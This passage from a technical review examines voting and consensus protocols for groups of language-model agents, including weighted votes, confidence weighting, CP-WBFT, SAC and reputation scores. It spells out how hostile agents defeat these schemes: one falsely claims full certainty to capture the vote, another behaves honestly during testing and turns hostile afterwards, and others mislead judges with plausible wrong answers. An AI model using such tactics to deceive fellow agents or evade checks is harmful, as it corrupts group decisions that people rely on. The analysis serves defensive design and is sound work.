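With four options, the strong agent's weight rises to 3.30 and each weak agent's to 1.50. The strong agent's vote now counts as much as 2.2 weak votes instead of 5.4, so three weak agents that agree can overrule it. Agreement among several agents is also stronger evidence, because wrong votes scatter over three options and rarely land on the same one by chance. The strong agent's share of the total weight falls to 35%, so if it is hostile, the group is right 47.5% of the time instead of never.

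Shuffling the answer options can't scatter wrong votes if one wrong option is tempting, because agents that fall for it will choose it wherever it appears in the list. Ai and colleagues tested 13,886 exam questions on which at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong answer. Majority vote got 17.2% of them right, and Optimal Weight got 24.8%, which is about what random guessing would score. Low scores were inevitable because the questions were selected for the models' failures, but they show how much of the theory's advantage depends on errors that don't coincide.

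### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The formula requires each agent's accuracy, which is normally measured on questions with known answers. *Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by having other language models grade each agent's past answers. Ai and colleagues instead work from how often the agents agree with each other. They call the accuracies first-order information and the patterns of agreement second-order information.

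Agents' accuracy can be estimated from how often they agree, without knowing any right answers, because accurate agents tend to agree on the right answer. With two options, agents that are independently right with probabilities p and q agree with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q). In the group of five, the strong agent agrees with each weak one on 58% of questions, and two weak ones agree on 52%. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.16 and 0.04, which are the products (2p−1)(2q−1) for each pair. For the strong agent, 2p−1 is therefore the square root of 0.16 × 0.16/0.04, which is 0.8, so p = 0.9.

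Their first method, OW-L, does this for all pairs at once by searching for the accuracies that best fit the observed agreement. The second, OW-I, uses a rule called Inverse Surprising Popularity to produce a provisional answer key, then grades the agents against it. The rule also works as a voting method on its own.

That rule adapts an older one that favors "surprisingly popular" answers, meaning those with more votes than expected. For each agent, Inverse Surprising Popularity estimates how likely that agent would be to choose an option if the other agents had answered differently. It subtracts these estimates from the option's vote count, and the option with the highest result wins. A vote from an agent that usually agrees with the others lowers the expected count for its option more, so it counts slightly more. In the group of five, the strong agent's vote counts as 1.16 and each weak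 agent's as 1.07.

These weights are much too close together to change any outcome there. Ai and colleagues prove that the rule "outperforms" majority voting in expectation for independent agents that do no worse than guessing, but the theorem compares the right answer's average margin. In the group of five, the right answer's average lead over an even split rises from 0.80 to 0.89 votes, but the group is still right 78.6% of the time.

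OW-I has the same problem. Graded against such a key, the strong agent appears to be right 79% of the time and the weak ones 70%, because the weak agents' answers helped determine the key. The strong agent's vote then counts for only 1.6 weak votes, and the outcome is again the same as under equal votes. With enough questions, OW-L recovers the true accuracies and reaches 90% accuracy.

A more realistic worry about the proofs is that agents tend to fail together because some questions are harder than others. Ai and colleagues extend their results to this case by assuming that the agents' answers to any one question are independent given its difficulty. The extension still assumes that an agent that answers wrongly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options.

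### How large are the gains?

In a simulation with two options and four agents that are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, majority vote scored 85.1%, Inverse Surprising Popularity 90.5% and the optimal weights 91.4%. Both gains over majority vote come entirely from breaking ties. The agents split two against two on 21% of questions, and majority vote then picks at random. Even the optimal weights never overrule a three-to-one majority here, because the best agent's weight of 2.20 is less than the other three's combined 2.64. A group with an odd number of similar agents would gain much less.

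Ai and colleagues also tested four real models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4) on three tasks: choosing the better of two chatbot replies, answering four-option exam questions, and predicting whether women in an Indian maternal health program would listen to its next phone message.

| Task | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight (OW-L and OW-I) | Best single model |
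|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Exam questions | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Health messages | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over majority vote range from about 0.5 to 1.5 points. They are small, but the first two tasks have tens of thousands of questions, so the gains are not due to chance. On the exam questions, using the best model alone would have been better. Ai and colleagues don't count this as a fair comparison, because without an answer key nobody would know which model was best.

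Gains were larger in groups of unequal models. The largest across 48 combinations of models and tasks was 14.2 points, on the health messages, where OW-L scored 84.3% and majority vote 70.1%. OW-L scored exactly the same in three other groups, and only GPT-3.5 and Phi-4 were in all four. Since changing the other two members didn't affect the score, OW-L was almost certainly following one model, presumably Phi-4, on every question. OW-I, whose answer key depends on the weaker members, scored 68.5% in the group with the largest gain, slightly below majority vote.

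The improvement is therefore greatest when one agent decides everything, and that is also when a single hostile agent can do the most damage.

### Agreement can't tell liars from experts

Ai and colleagues didn't test hostile agents, and their method can fail to identify them. Suppose two hostile agents always choose the wrong answer to two-option questions, and three honest agents are each right 60% of the time. The hostile agents agree with each other on every question and with each honest agent on 40% of questions. These rates would be the same if the hostile agents were always right and the honest agents were right 40% of the time. The assumption that every agent does at least as well as guessing usually rules out such a reversal, but here that assumption is false in both cases.

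A group can set its agents' voting weights by testing them on a few questions with known answers. Stan and Napoletano did this with a three-model council, and about 25 questions were enough for their method and for the rival methods that also received labeled data. In their attacks, honest members had measured reliabilities of 0.55 to 0.66 and corrupted ones 0.18 to 0.24. An agent with a reliability below one half gets a negative log-odds weight, so its vote for an answer counts as evidence against that answer. A consistent liar's votes are then so informative that the council was sometimes more accurate under attack than without one. The method fails against an agent that answers the test questions honestly and turns hostile afterwards, because the agent keeps the weight it earned until somebody measures it again.

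## Can an agent's confidence serve as its voting weight?

Weighting an agent by its track record gives it the same weight on every question, although it may know some answers and guess at others. Suppose an agent is always right on half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which understates its accuracy on the first half and overstates it on the second. If the agent could report how sure it was of each answer, the group could weight its votes better without an answer key.

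The log-odds formula can use reported confidence directly. Suppose one agent answers "yes" with 90% confidence and two answer "no" with 70% each, the figures are accurate, and the agents err independently. "Yes" gets a weight of ln 9 = 2.20 and "no" gets 2 × 0.85 = 1.69. The probability of "yes" is 62%, so the group should answer "yes" even though most agents said "no".

The formula needs calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. An agent that claims 99% but is right only 70% of the time gets a weight of 4.60 instead of 0.85, enough to outvote five equally able agents that correctly report 70%.

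### Adding up stated confidence

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) introduced an early version of confidence-weighted voting for language models. Three models (ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2) each give an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. They then see each other's responses, including the confidence scores, and debate until all three agree or three rounds have passed. If they still disagree, a confidence-weighted vote decides the answer.

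Models tend to report high confidence for nearly everything, which makes the numbers hard to tell apart. ReConcile therefore spreads them out before adding them up:

| Stated confidence | Voting weight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| between 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

In the example, "yes" gets 0.8 and "no" gets 0.6, so the lone agent wins, as it does under the log-odds formula. Adding the raw confidences would give "yes" 0.9 and "no" 1.4, so the majority would win. With raw confidences, a two-to-one majority always wins if all three agents report more than 50%, because its two confidences add up to more than 1 and the lone agent's can't exceed 1.

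On 100 commonsense questions, the weighted vote got 79.0% right and a plain majority vote 77.1%. Taking the most confident agent's answer did worst, at 74.7%. These gaps are small given that results varied by up to two points between runs, and that Chen and colleagues chose their weights after comparing several sets that scored between 77% and 79%. Using three different models mattered far more than confidence did, since accuracy fell to 72.2% with three copies of ChatGPT.

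### Models overstate their confidence

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models argue policy questions in 60 three-round debates. After each speech, each side privately estimated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so accurate estimates would average 50%. The average was 72.9% before either side had seen the other's case and 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished above 75%.

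Even models that debated a copy of themselves, and had been told their chance of winning was exactly 50%, ended with 57.1% confidence that they would win. The experiment measured confidence in winning a debate, not in having the right answer, and some of the models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, are no longer new. But debate alone raised confidence on both sides, which is a concern for any group that debates before it votes.

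Newer evidence is also discouraging. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averages over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in long runs.

### Training can improve calibration

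Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to report their confidence more accurately. If w is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is proportional to log(w) when the answer is right and log(1−w) when it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time averages −0.61 by stating 0.7 and −0.93 by stating 0.95, and its average reward is highest when its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

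The training worked only on hard questions. On easier ones, the models were usually right and stated full confidence, which left little to learn from.

After training, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 26 to 17 percentage points for Llama and from 22 to 15 for Qwen. Voting depends more on whether right answers come with higher confidence than wrong ones. Qwen gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 58% of the time before training, barely better than chance, and 75% of the time after. Llama improved from 64% to 76%, so both models still give a wrong answer higher confidence about a quarter of the time.

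Zhu and colleagues then trained the models to take each other's confidence into account and ran debates among five copies. As a control, they trained models to choose among the answers without rewarding accurate confidence. When both kinds of group started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the confidence-trained groups did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, typically by one or two points.

Weighting votes by confidence can help if agents are more confident when they are right, as a simple model shows. Suppose each agent keeps a tally for every option and adds the other agents' answers to it in each round. If agents are right 60% of the time, then on average 60% of the added votes support the right answer. Debate therefore doesn't help an agent that already gives the right answer a 60% chance, because its belief stays the same on average. Now suppose agents add confidences instead of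 whole votes, and average confidence is 0.8 for right answers and 0.6 for wrong ones. The right answer now receives 0.48 out of every 0.72 added, or 67%, so belief in it tends to rise.

If the confidences are reversed, the right answer receives only 53% and belief in it tends to fall. Zhu and colleagues prove that debate helps, assuming that confidence correlates with correctness, and they acknowledge that poor calibration could weaken the effect. A hostile agent can deliberately break this assumption by reporting high confidence in wrong answers.

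### Letting the most confident answer win

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, made confidence the basis of a protocol meant to withstand Byzantine agents. They call it CP-WBFT, for confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance, and the AAAI conference published it in 2026. It has three steps:

1. Each agent answers the question, and a "probe" gives the answer a confidence between 0 and 1.
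2. Each agent compares its confidence with its neighbors' and adopts the answer of a neighbor that is more confident.
3. The group picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only as a tie-breaker.

The probe comes in two versions. The prompt-level probe prompts the agent to state its confidence as a number after its answer. The hidden-level probe uses the agent's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text. It averages the activations at one middle layer over the whole answer, compresses the result from 4,096 numbers to 256, and feeds these to a simple classifier. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier on answers already marked right or wrong, and it estimates the probability that a new answer is right.

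If every agent hears every other and adopts the most confident answer it sees, they all hold the most confident agent's answer after the second step, and the third step has no effect on the result. In ReConcile's comparison, a nearly identical rule did worse than a majority vote.

### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT works with six Byzantine agents out of seven, when the classical limit is two. They tested it on grade-school math, commonsense questions, and a safety task made up largely of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty. The table shows their results when every agent could communicate with every other agent.

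| Task | Probe | Agents right before | Agents right after | Group answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Stated confidence | 70.0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| Math | Hidden-level | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety | Stated confidence | 25.7% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Safety | Hidden-level | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Commonsense | Stated confidence | 41.4% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Commonsense | Hidden-level | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |

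The hidden-level results look very strong, but the Byzantine agents were weaker models that followed the protocol and did not try to deceive the others. The tests of stated confidence used GPT-3.5-turbo for the Byzantine agents and GPT-4o-mini for the one honest agent, while the hidden-level tests used Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, respectively. In the math test with stated confidence, the six "malicious" agents must have been right about 65% of the time at the start, even if the honest one was always right.

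Each task also had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues selected to separate the strong model from the weak one. In the hidden-level tests, the starting accuracy was 14.3%, or one in seven, which is the result when the strong agent gets all ten questions right and the six weak agents get them all wrong.

The third step averages confidence, so six copies of a model that give the same answer with the same confidence count exactly as much as one. The test therefore mainly shows whether the probe rates the stronger model's right answer above the weaker model's wrong one. Zheng and colleagues also ran it with 14 Byzantine agents out of 15, and the hidden-level version again scored 100%, as expected from a rule that barely depends on how many agents give each answer.

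Ten successes out of ten are weak evidence, as in the tests of the filter on extreme values, and the questions here were all hand-picked. On a larger set of commonsense questions, the probes ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 70% of the time. If comparing the two models were equally hard, ten successes in a row would happen about 3% of the time.

A further problem with stated confidence appears only when one compares two of the paper's tables. Before designing CP-WBFT, Zheng and colleagues let the same models discuss the same ten safety questions without reporting any confidence. When every agent heard every other, the group got eight right without stated confidence and three with it. On math, both methods got nine right. Other network shapes gave mixed results, and ten questions can't settle much, but these tables give little reason to think that asking agents to state their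 confidence helped.

These results are consistent with the requirement that n ≥ 3f+1. That requirement is meant for members that may do anything, but the members here followed the protocol. It also concerns agreement among the honest members, which is automatic when there is only one, whereas Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy.

### One liar who claims certainty

A single deliberate liar can defeat this rule. Suppose six honest agents give the right answer with confidence 0.95, and a seventh gives a wrong answer with confidence 1.0. The wrong answer wins because its average confidence is higher. Adding sixty more honest agents at 0.95 would not change the result, because the right answer's average would still be 0.95.

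Other rules treat the same seven reports very differently:

| Rule | Right answer (six agents at 0.95) | Wrong answer (one agent at 1.0) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 6 | 1 | Right answer |
| ReConcile's weights, added up | 4.8 | 1.0 | Right answer |
| Log-odds, confidence capped at 0.95 | 17.7 | 2.9 | Right answer |
| Log-odds, no cap | 17.7 | infinite | Wrong answer |
| Average confidence (CP-WBFT) | 0.95 | 1.0 | Wrong answer |

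Adding up limited weights preserves the larger group's advantage, which averaging discards. But replacing the average with a sum would not fix CP-WBFT, because the honest agents may already have adopted the liar's answer in the second step, before the votes are counted. In that case, all seven agents would vote for the liar's answer.

Summing the agents' weights doesn't solve the problem in a small group either. Under ReConcile's weights, a liar claiming a confidence of 1.0 ties with two honest agents who each report 0.85, and beats two who each report 0.7. Good calibration makes this worse, because an honest agent that has learned to admit doubt loses weight while the liar doesn't.

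Lee and colleagues tested the stated-confidence version of CP-WBFT against this kind of attack. Their seven agents were four strong models, two weaker ones and one adversary. The adversary used a crude strategy, replaying a weak model's answer to an unrelated question and always claiming confidence 1.0.

On 30 commonsense questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model, GPT-4o as the weak one, and every agent receiving messages from every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. These averages count the adversary as always wrong. The six honest agents' average fell from about 81% to 17%. The strong agents, the weak agents and the group's majority answer all finished at 16.7%, or five of 30 questions, as expected if the honest agents always agreed. The protocol appears to have led honest agents to abandon right answers and agree almost perfectly, mostly on wrong ones.

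This is one of the more extreme results, and it rests on few questions. Lee and colleagues also ran full test sets with small open models and found smaller losses. Average accuracy fell from 56.6% to 45.5% on 500 math problems and from 46.7% to 34.7% across five commonsense benchmarks. A separate test on 100 math problems shows the mechanism. The strong agents dropped from 81% to 50% while the weak ones rose from 23% to 49%, so the protocol pulled good and bad agents to nearly the same level.

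Better models did not help. Lee and colleagues tested four agents running GPT-5.6-sol alongside three adversaries on a set of competition math problems. Each of the four solved every problem when working alone, but after CP-WBFT they were right on 10%. A simple majority vote on the seven agents' first answers would have scored 100%, because four of them were correct.

The number of adversaries made little difference to accuracy. With four strong agents and every agent hearing every other, average accuracy on 30 math problems ended at 31.4% with one adversary, 30.5% with two and 34.3% with three. This fits the rule, under which one agent reporting a confidence of 1.0 has as much influence as several.

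Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method that ignores the sender's reported confidence, so they had a reason to choose an attack that suits their design. But the attack needs no skill or knowledge of the question, and any protocol that lets agents set their own weight has to withstand it.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

The hidden-level probe addresses this attack. An agent can write "confidence 1.0" after any answer, but that claim doesn't affect the score if a trusted program computes the score from the agent's activations. Lee and colleagues did not test this version, so their results are not evidence against it.

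The hidden-level probe requires access to every agent's internals, which is feasible when one operator runs open models on its own machines. When a group combines models from several companies over the internet, usually only their text is available. Zheng and colleagues used the probe only on Llama models and relied on stated confidence for the GPT models.

The probe also requires an answer key, which using confidence was supposed to avoid. Each model needs its own classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and the best layer to read differs between models. For math, it was layer 12 in Llama 3.1 and layer 16 in Llama 3. On test questions, the best classifiers correctly classified about 85% of math answers, 93% to 95% of safety answers, and only 75% to 78% of commonsense answers.

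Zheng and colleagues also did not test the probe on deceptive agents. They trained their classifiers on honest mistakes, and a model's activations may differ when it is instructed to argue for a wrong answer but would otherwise give the right one. An agent misled by a false document could be highly confident in a wrong answer, and weighting its vote by an accurate measure of that confidence would help the error spread. An attacker who runs the agent on their own machine can send any activations they choose, so the score is again self-reported.

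Another option falls between the two probes in what it requires. When Ju and colleagues ran CP-WBFT against their trained insider, their program calculated each agent's confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own output as it wrote, instead of letting the agent state a confidence. They chose this version to give CP-WBFT its best chance, since an agent can't raise such a score just by claiming to be certain. It requires no trained classifier, but someone the group trusts must still run every model or have access to those probabilities.

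## Can agents judge each other's answers instead?

When a group can't trust its members' stated confidence or inspect their models, the agent that receives a message can rate it instead. The sender's claims about its own answer then have no effect.

### Each agent scores its neighbors

Lee and colleagues built a protocol on this idea and named it Self-Anchored Consensus, or SAC. Each agent first answers the question alone and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. Every round then has four steps:

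1. The agent sends its current answer to its neighbors, meaning the agents it is linked to.
2. It scores each answer it receives and ignores anything the sender claimed about it.
3. It discards up to F answers, lowest scores first, but only answers that score below its own. F is the number of Byzantine neighbors it is prepared for.
4. It reads the remaining answers, sorted by score, and either writes a new answer or keeps its old one. It then scores the result.

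Suppose F = 2 and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbors' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. It discards the answers scored 0.5 and 0.1 and reads the rest. It keeps the answer scored 0.6, although that is also below 0.7, because it can discard at most two. If the agent had scored its own answer 0.4, it would have discarded only the answer scored 0.1.

The rule adapts the W-MSR filter from numbers to text. Quality scores need trimming only at the bottom, not at both ends, but this means SAC never removes a wrong answer that the receiver rates above its own.

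SAC needs n(1+2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds, because each agent makes one call for its first answer and two per round, one to score and one to rewrite. Seven agents need 49 calls for three rounds, compared with seven for a plain vote. Lee and colleagues ran six rounds in their experiments, which would take 91 calls with seven agents. The formula assumes that an agent scores all the answers in a single call, but their published scoring prompt handles one answer at a time. Used that way, three rounds would take about 175 calls if all seven agents receive each other's answers.

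### How many links the network needs

An agent with only F neighbors could discard everything it receives and be left with only its own answer. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be (F+1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has an agent with r or more neighbors outside that group.

Suppose four agents form a ring, where A is linked to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A. If F = 1, the ring would have to be 2-robust. It isn't, because with A and B in one group and C and D in the other, each agent has only one neighbor outside its own group. If A and B hold the answer 12, C and D hold 15, and every agent prefers its own answer, each agent discards the one message from the other group, so the two groups never influence each other.

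If all four agents hear each other, every agent has two neighbors on the other side and can discard only one. A fully connected network of n agents is ⌈n/2⌉-robust, so seven agents can use F = 3. The two groups of four that stayed at 10 and 40 under W-MSR failed for the same reason as the ring.

Lee and colleagues prove two properties of (F+1)-robust networks. First, if a reliable agent has at most F Byzantine neighbors, every answer that passes its filter scores at least as high as the lowest score the agent gave to any reliable agent's answer. The proof uses the same counting argument as the one for the filter on numbers. Second, even after every agent has discarded F neighbors, at least one agent can still reach all the others, directly or through other agents.

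Neither property ensures that the filter keeps right answers and discards wrong ones. Suppose A, B and C have the right answer, D is hostile, and F = 1. A scores its own answer 0.9 and B's 0.85, but it is misled by C's unusual phrasing and scores that answer 0.3, below the 0.4 it gives D's lie. The filter discards C's right answer and keeps D's lie. The guarantee still holds, because D's score is higher than C's.

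The link property has a similar gap, because the agent that can reach everyone may be hostile. In a group of seven with three liars, an agent that is sure of a wrong answer can discard its three honest neighbors and keep reading only the liars. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident weak agent may mark down right answers and stay stuck on its wrong one. The properties also don't guarantee agreement, so F = 3 doesn't conflict with the classical limit of two Byzantine members in seven.

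### How well does SAC work?

When every agent heard from every other, the majority of the honest agents ended up with the right answer on 78% of 100 math problems and 83% of 30 commonsense questions under SAC. Under CP-WBFT, the confidence-weighted protocol of Zheng and colleagues, the figures were 49% and 17%.

Those gaps mostly reflect how badly CP-WBFT fails against a false claim of certainty. A more demanding comparison is with one strong agent working alone. On the math problems, the strong agents averaged 81% before any discussion, and the whole group's majority answer was right 80% of the time after six rounds. The extra calls therefore gave no improvement over a strong agent alone, although the weak agents improved from 26% to 34%. With small open models on a set of 500 math problems, the group did better than its strong agents, which began at 68% while the group's majority finished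 at 74%. Lee and colleagues don't report a majority vote on the agents' first answers, so it's unclear how much of that gain a plain vote would have achieved.

The four GPT-5.6-sol agents scored only 10% on the competition problems with CP-WBFT, but 93% with SAC. They had scored 100% alone, so some honest agents gave up right answers even with SAC.

The commonsense results also depend on when the protocol stops. The strong agents' accuracy was 83% at the start, 67% after one round, between 70% and 80% over the next four, and 83% after the sixth. Stopping one round earlier would have left it at 70%. The set has only 30 questions, so each one is worth more than three points, and both the swings and the good final figure may be mostly noise.

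The attack was also easy for SAC to handle, because a receiver has little trouble rejecting an answer to an unrelated question. A persuasive wrong answer to the actual question would be a much better test. Ju and colleagues ran a similar filter against their trained insider, and their results appear below with the other adaptive attacks.

### Voting on one leader's answer

SAC leaves every agent with its own answer. Some systems, especially those that run on a blockchain, need to record a single answer, and they often copy the classical protocols in which a leader makes a proposal and the others vote on it. BlockAgents, a system from 2024, has some agents propose answers and others evaluate them. The first evaluator to publish a valid block of evaluations becomes the leader, and the evaluators debate that block until a majority supports it. If they don't reach a majority within a set number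 of rounds, a new leader starts over.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, give the voters unequal weights. Each voter answers the question itself and supports the leader's answer unless it considers its own better. A voter's weight is

W = αA + βB, with α + β = 1

where A is its share of the group's total quality score and B its share of the total trust score. With α = β = 0.5, a voter with 30% of the quality and 10% of the trust has 20% of the votes. The leader's answer passes if it gets more than two thirds of the weight, and a second round of voting confirms it.

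The leader sets these weights based on how it rates the other agents' earlier answers and votes. A hostile leader could therefore give most of the weight to its allies. The safety proof doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that f faulty agents out of n hold at most f/n of the weight.

Luo and colleagues tested the voting by simulation. They drew the trust values from normal distributions instead of measuring them, and took the quality scores from 15 volunteers who rated ten models. Their measure of "consensus security" is the rate at which votes pass, which is closer to liveness than to accuracy. This rate rose as trust became more unequal, but that can easily happen without any gain in safety. If ten equal voters each approve an answer with probability 60%, the vote gets the seven approvals it needs 38% of the time. If one voter holds 70% of the weight, the vote passes whenever that voter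 approves, which is 60% of the time.

The volunteers also rated the system's answers 8.8% higher than those of the same models without the voting protocol. These ratings measure satisfaction, and the tasks included poetry and cooking advice as well as math.

### Many answers and many judges

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, object to leaders because a faulty one wastes a round, and because a quorum may accept a mediocre answer from an honest one while better answers exist. Their system, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Worker agents answer the question in parallel without seeing each other's work, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or contains bad reasoning. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them with a geometric median, and the system picks the answer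 with the best combined score. Jo and Park assume that most workers and most evaluators are honest.

The geometric median of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers it is the ordinary median. Suppose, to keep the example small, that there are only two criteria and that four honest evaluators give an answer the scores (14, 14), (14, 16), (16, 14) and (16, 16). The average and the geometric median are both (15, 15). A hostile fifth evaluator then tries to sink the answer:

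| Fifth evaluator's scores | Average | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| none | (15, 15) | (15, 15) |
| (0, 0) | (12, 12) | (14.4, 14.4) |
| (−1000, −1000), if the scale allowed it | (−188, −188) | (14.4, 14.4) |

Each score in effect pulls the median toward itself with the same force, however far away it is. The hostile evaluator gains nothing by exaggerating, because a score of minus a thousand pulls no harder than a score of zero. The median moves only slightly before the four honest scores balance that pull. If the honest evaluators disagree widely, their pulls partly cancel and the median moves further, a weakness that Jo and Park acknowledge.

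DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 hard multiple-choice exam questions correctly, compared with 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a majority quorum. Its workers were small open models, and its evaluators were larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3.

But Jo and Park didn't run the quorum protocols. They ranked the workers' answers and assumed that the leader would propose the worst answer that could pass, which with nine workers is the fourth-ranked answer for the two-thirds quorum and the fifth for the majority. The fourth-ranked answer gets six of nine votes, from its own author and the five workers ranked below it. A real leader would often have a better answer. The comparison is therefore between the evaluators' first, fourth and fifth choices, and a gap of seven questions in 100 between the first and the fourth could easily be chance. Jo and Park also don't compare DecentLLMs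 with a simple vote among the workers.

DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were Byzantine, while the time for the leader-based designs grew almost in proportion to the number of Byzantine agents. Jo and Park simulated the leader-based designs and assumed the worst case, in which the hostile leaders all come one after another. If three of ten agents are hostile and the order is random, the chance that all three lead before any honest agent is 1 in 120. The worst case matters more if an attacker can predict who will lead and target that agent.

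Jo and Park tested the effect of hostile evaluators on one question with ten workers and eight honest evaluators, adding the hostile ones one at a time. Each hostile evaluator gave 100 points to a hostile worker's answer and zero to the others. A right answer won with up to six hostile evaluators. With seven, the hostile worker's answer won, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest.

The paper gives the scores for this question, so readers can calculate how simpler methods would have done. A plain average would have chosen a right answer with up to five hostile evaluators, one fewer than the geometric median. An ordinary median of the evaluators' total scores would have chosen a right answer even with all seven. Averages do fairly well here because a hostile evaluator can't give a score below 0 or above 100. The hostile worker was also easy to spot, since Jo and Park created it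 by inserting advertisements into its answers and changing numbers at random.

### When the judge can't solve the problem

Taking the median of the judges' scores protects the group against a minority of dishonest judges. But if most of the honest judges fall for a plausible wrong answer, the median score reflects their mistake. An attacker can then succeed with one convincing worker, without controlling any judges.

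Honest judges do make such mistakes. On Jo and Park's example question, one wrong answer got a combined score of 83.0, while a right one got 80.4. Evaluators gave another right answer scores from 19 to 100.

Judges are weakest on hard problems and against strong models' errors, where the group needs them most. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025, as cited in Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge's performance depends significantly on whether it can answer the question itself. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 14 open models and GPT-4o judged each other's answers to more than 4,400 problems with known solutions. The judges rejected right answers more often on harder problems, and they had more trouble detecting the errors of strong models than those of weak ones. Lee and colleagues' adversary, a weak model answering the wrong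 question, is therefore about as easy an opponent as one could choose.

A stronger model isn't always a more useful judge. Better problem-solvers were generally better judges on problems of medium difficulty, but they had no advantage on easy problems, and on hard ones greater skill helped only above a certain level. In some cases GPT-4o was no more useful as a judge than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

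SAC depends heavily on this ability, since its scoring prompt tells the receiver to solve the problem itself and then compare answers. The score therefore roughly measures whether the sender's answer matches the receiver's second attempt. A receiver that gets the problem wrong will give a low score to the right answer and a high score to any wrong answer that resembles its own.

Judges from the same family of models bring a further problem. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy improves when a model keeps producing answers until a judge accepts one. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, about 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 80% of wrong answers instead, only 63% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 3 points.

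Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, Lu and colleagues found that judging helped most when the judge came from a different model family and least when a model judged itself. Better problem-solvers were more accurate judges overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. This is a concern for SAC, which uses each agent's score for its own answer as the cutoff for everyone else's. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the four strong agents also ran on the same model. A group of agents from several families should judge better, though Lu and colleagues didn't test this with hostile agents.

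*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. Models checked their own solutions to difficult open-ended math problems step by step, and human experts marked the same steps. Every model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This suggests that checking is easier than solving, but a judge that approved every step would already score as high as the model's solving rate, because it would agree with the experts on every correct step. A judge also needs steps to check, and SAC prompts agents for only a number when they rewrite math answers.

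A group could test its judges on some questions with known answers and use the results to correct their bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of known answers needed to measure the model's accuracy by more than half. A group that wants to know how accurate its strongest agent is must therefore still check many of that agent's answers against the truth.

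## How does a track record become a trust score?

Once somebody has checked an agent's answers, the group needs a rule that turns the agent's successes and failures into a trust weight and updates that weight as new results arrive. Online marketplaces faced the same problem earlier. In their survey of reputation systems, Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe how parties rate each other, for example after a sale, and how the system combines each party's ratings into a score that others consult before dealing with that party. *MiniRep* (2026) notes that several platforms already compute such scores for language-model agents.

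### Counting successes and failures

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) gives a simple formula:

score = (1 + good) / (2 + good + bad)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad results so far. The table follows an agent that is right twice, wrong once, and then right twice more.

| Latest result | Good | Bad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| right | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
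| right | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| wrong | 2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| right | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| right | 4 | 1 | 0.71 |

The name comes from the Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. The method starts by treating every reliability as equally likely, then shifts the curve toward 1 after each success and toward 0 after each failure. The score is the curve's mean. The extra 1 and 2 in the formula keep an agent from reaching a perfect score after one lucky answer.

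They also keep log-odds weights finite for an agent with a perfect record. If p is the Beta score, ln(p/(1−p)) simplifies to

w = ln((1 + good) / (1 + bad))

so ten right answers out of ten give a weight of ln 11 = 2.40.

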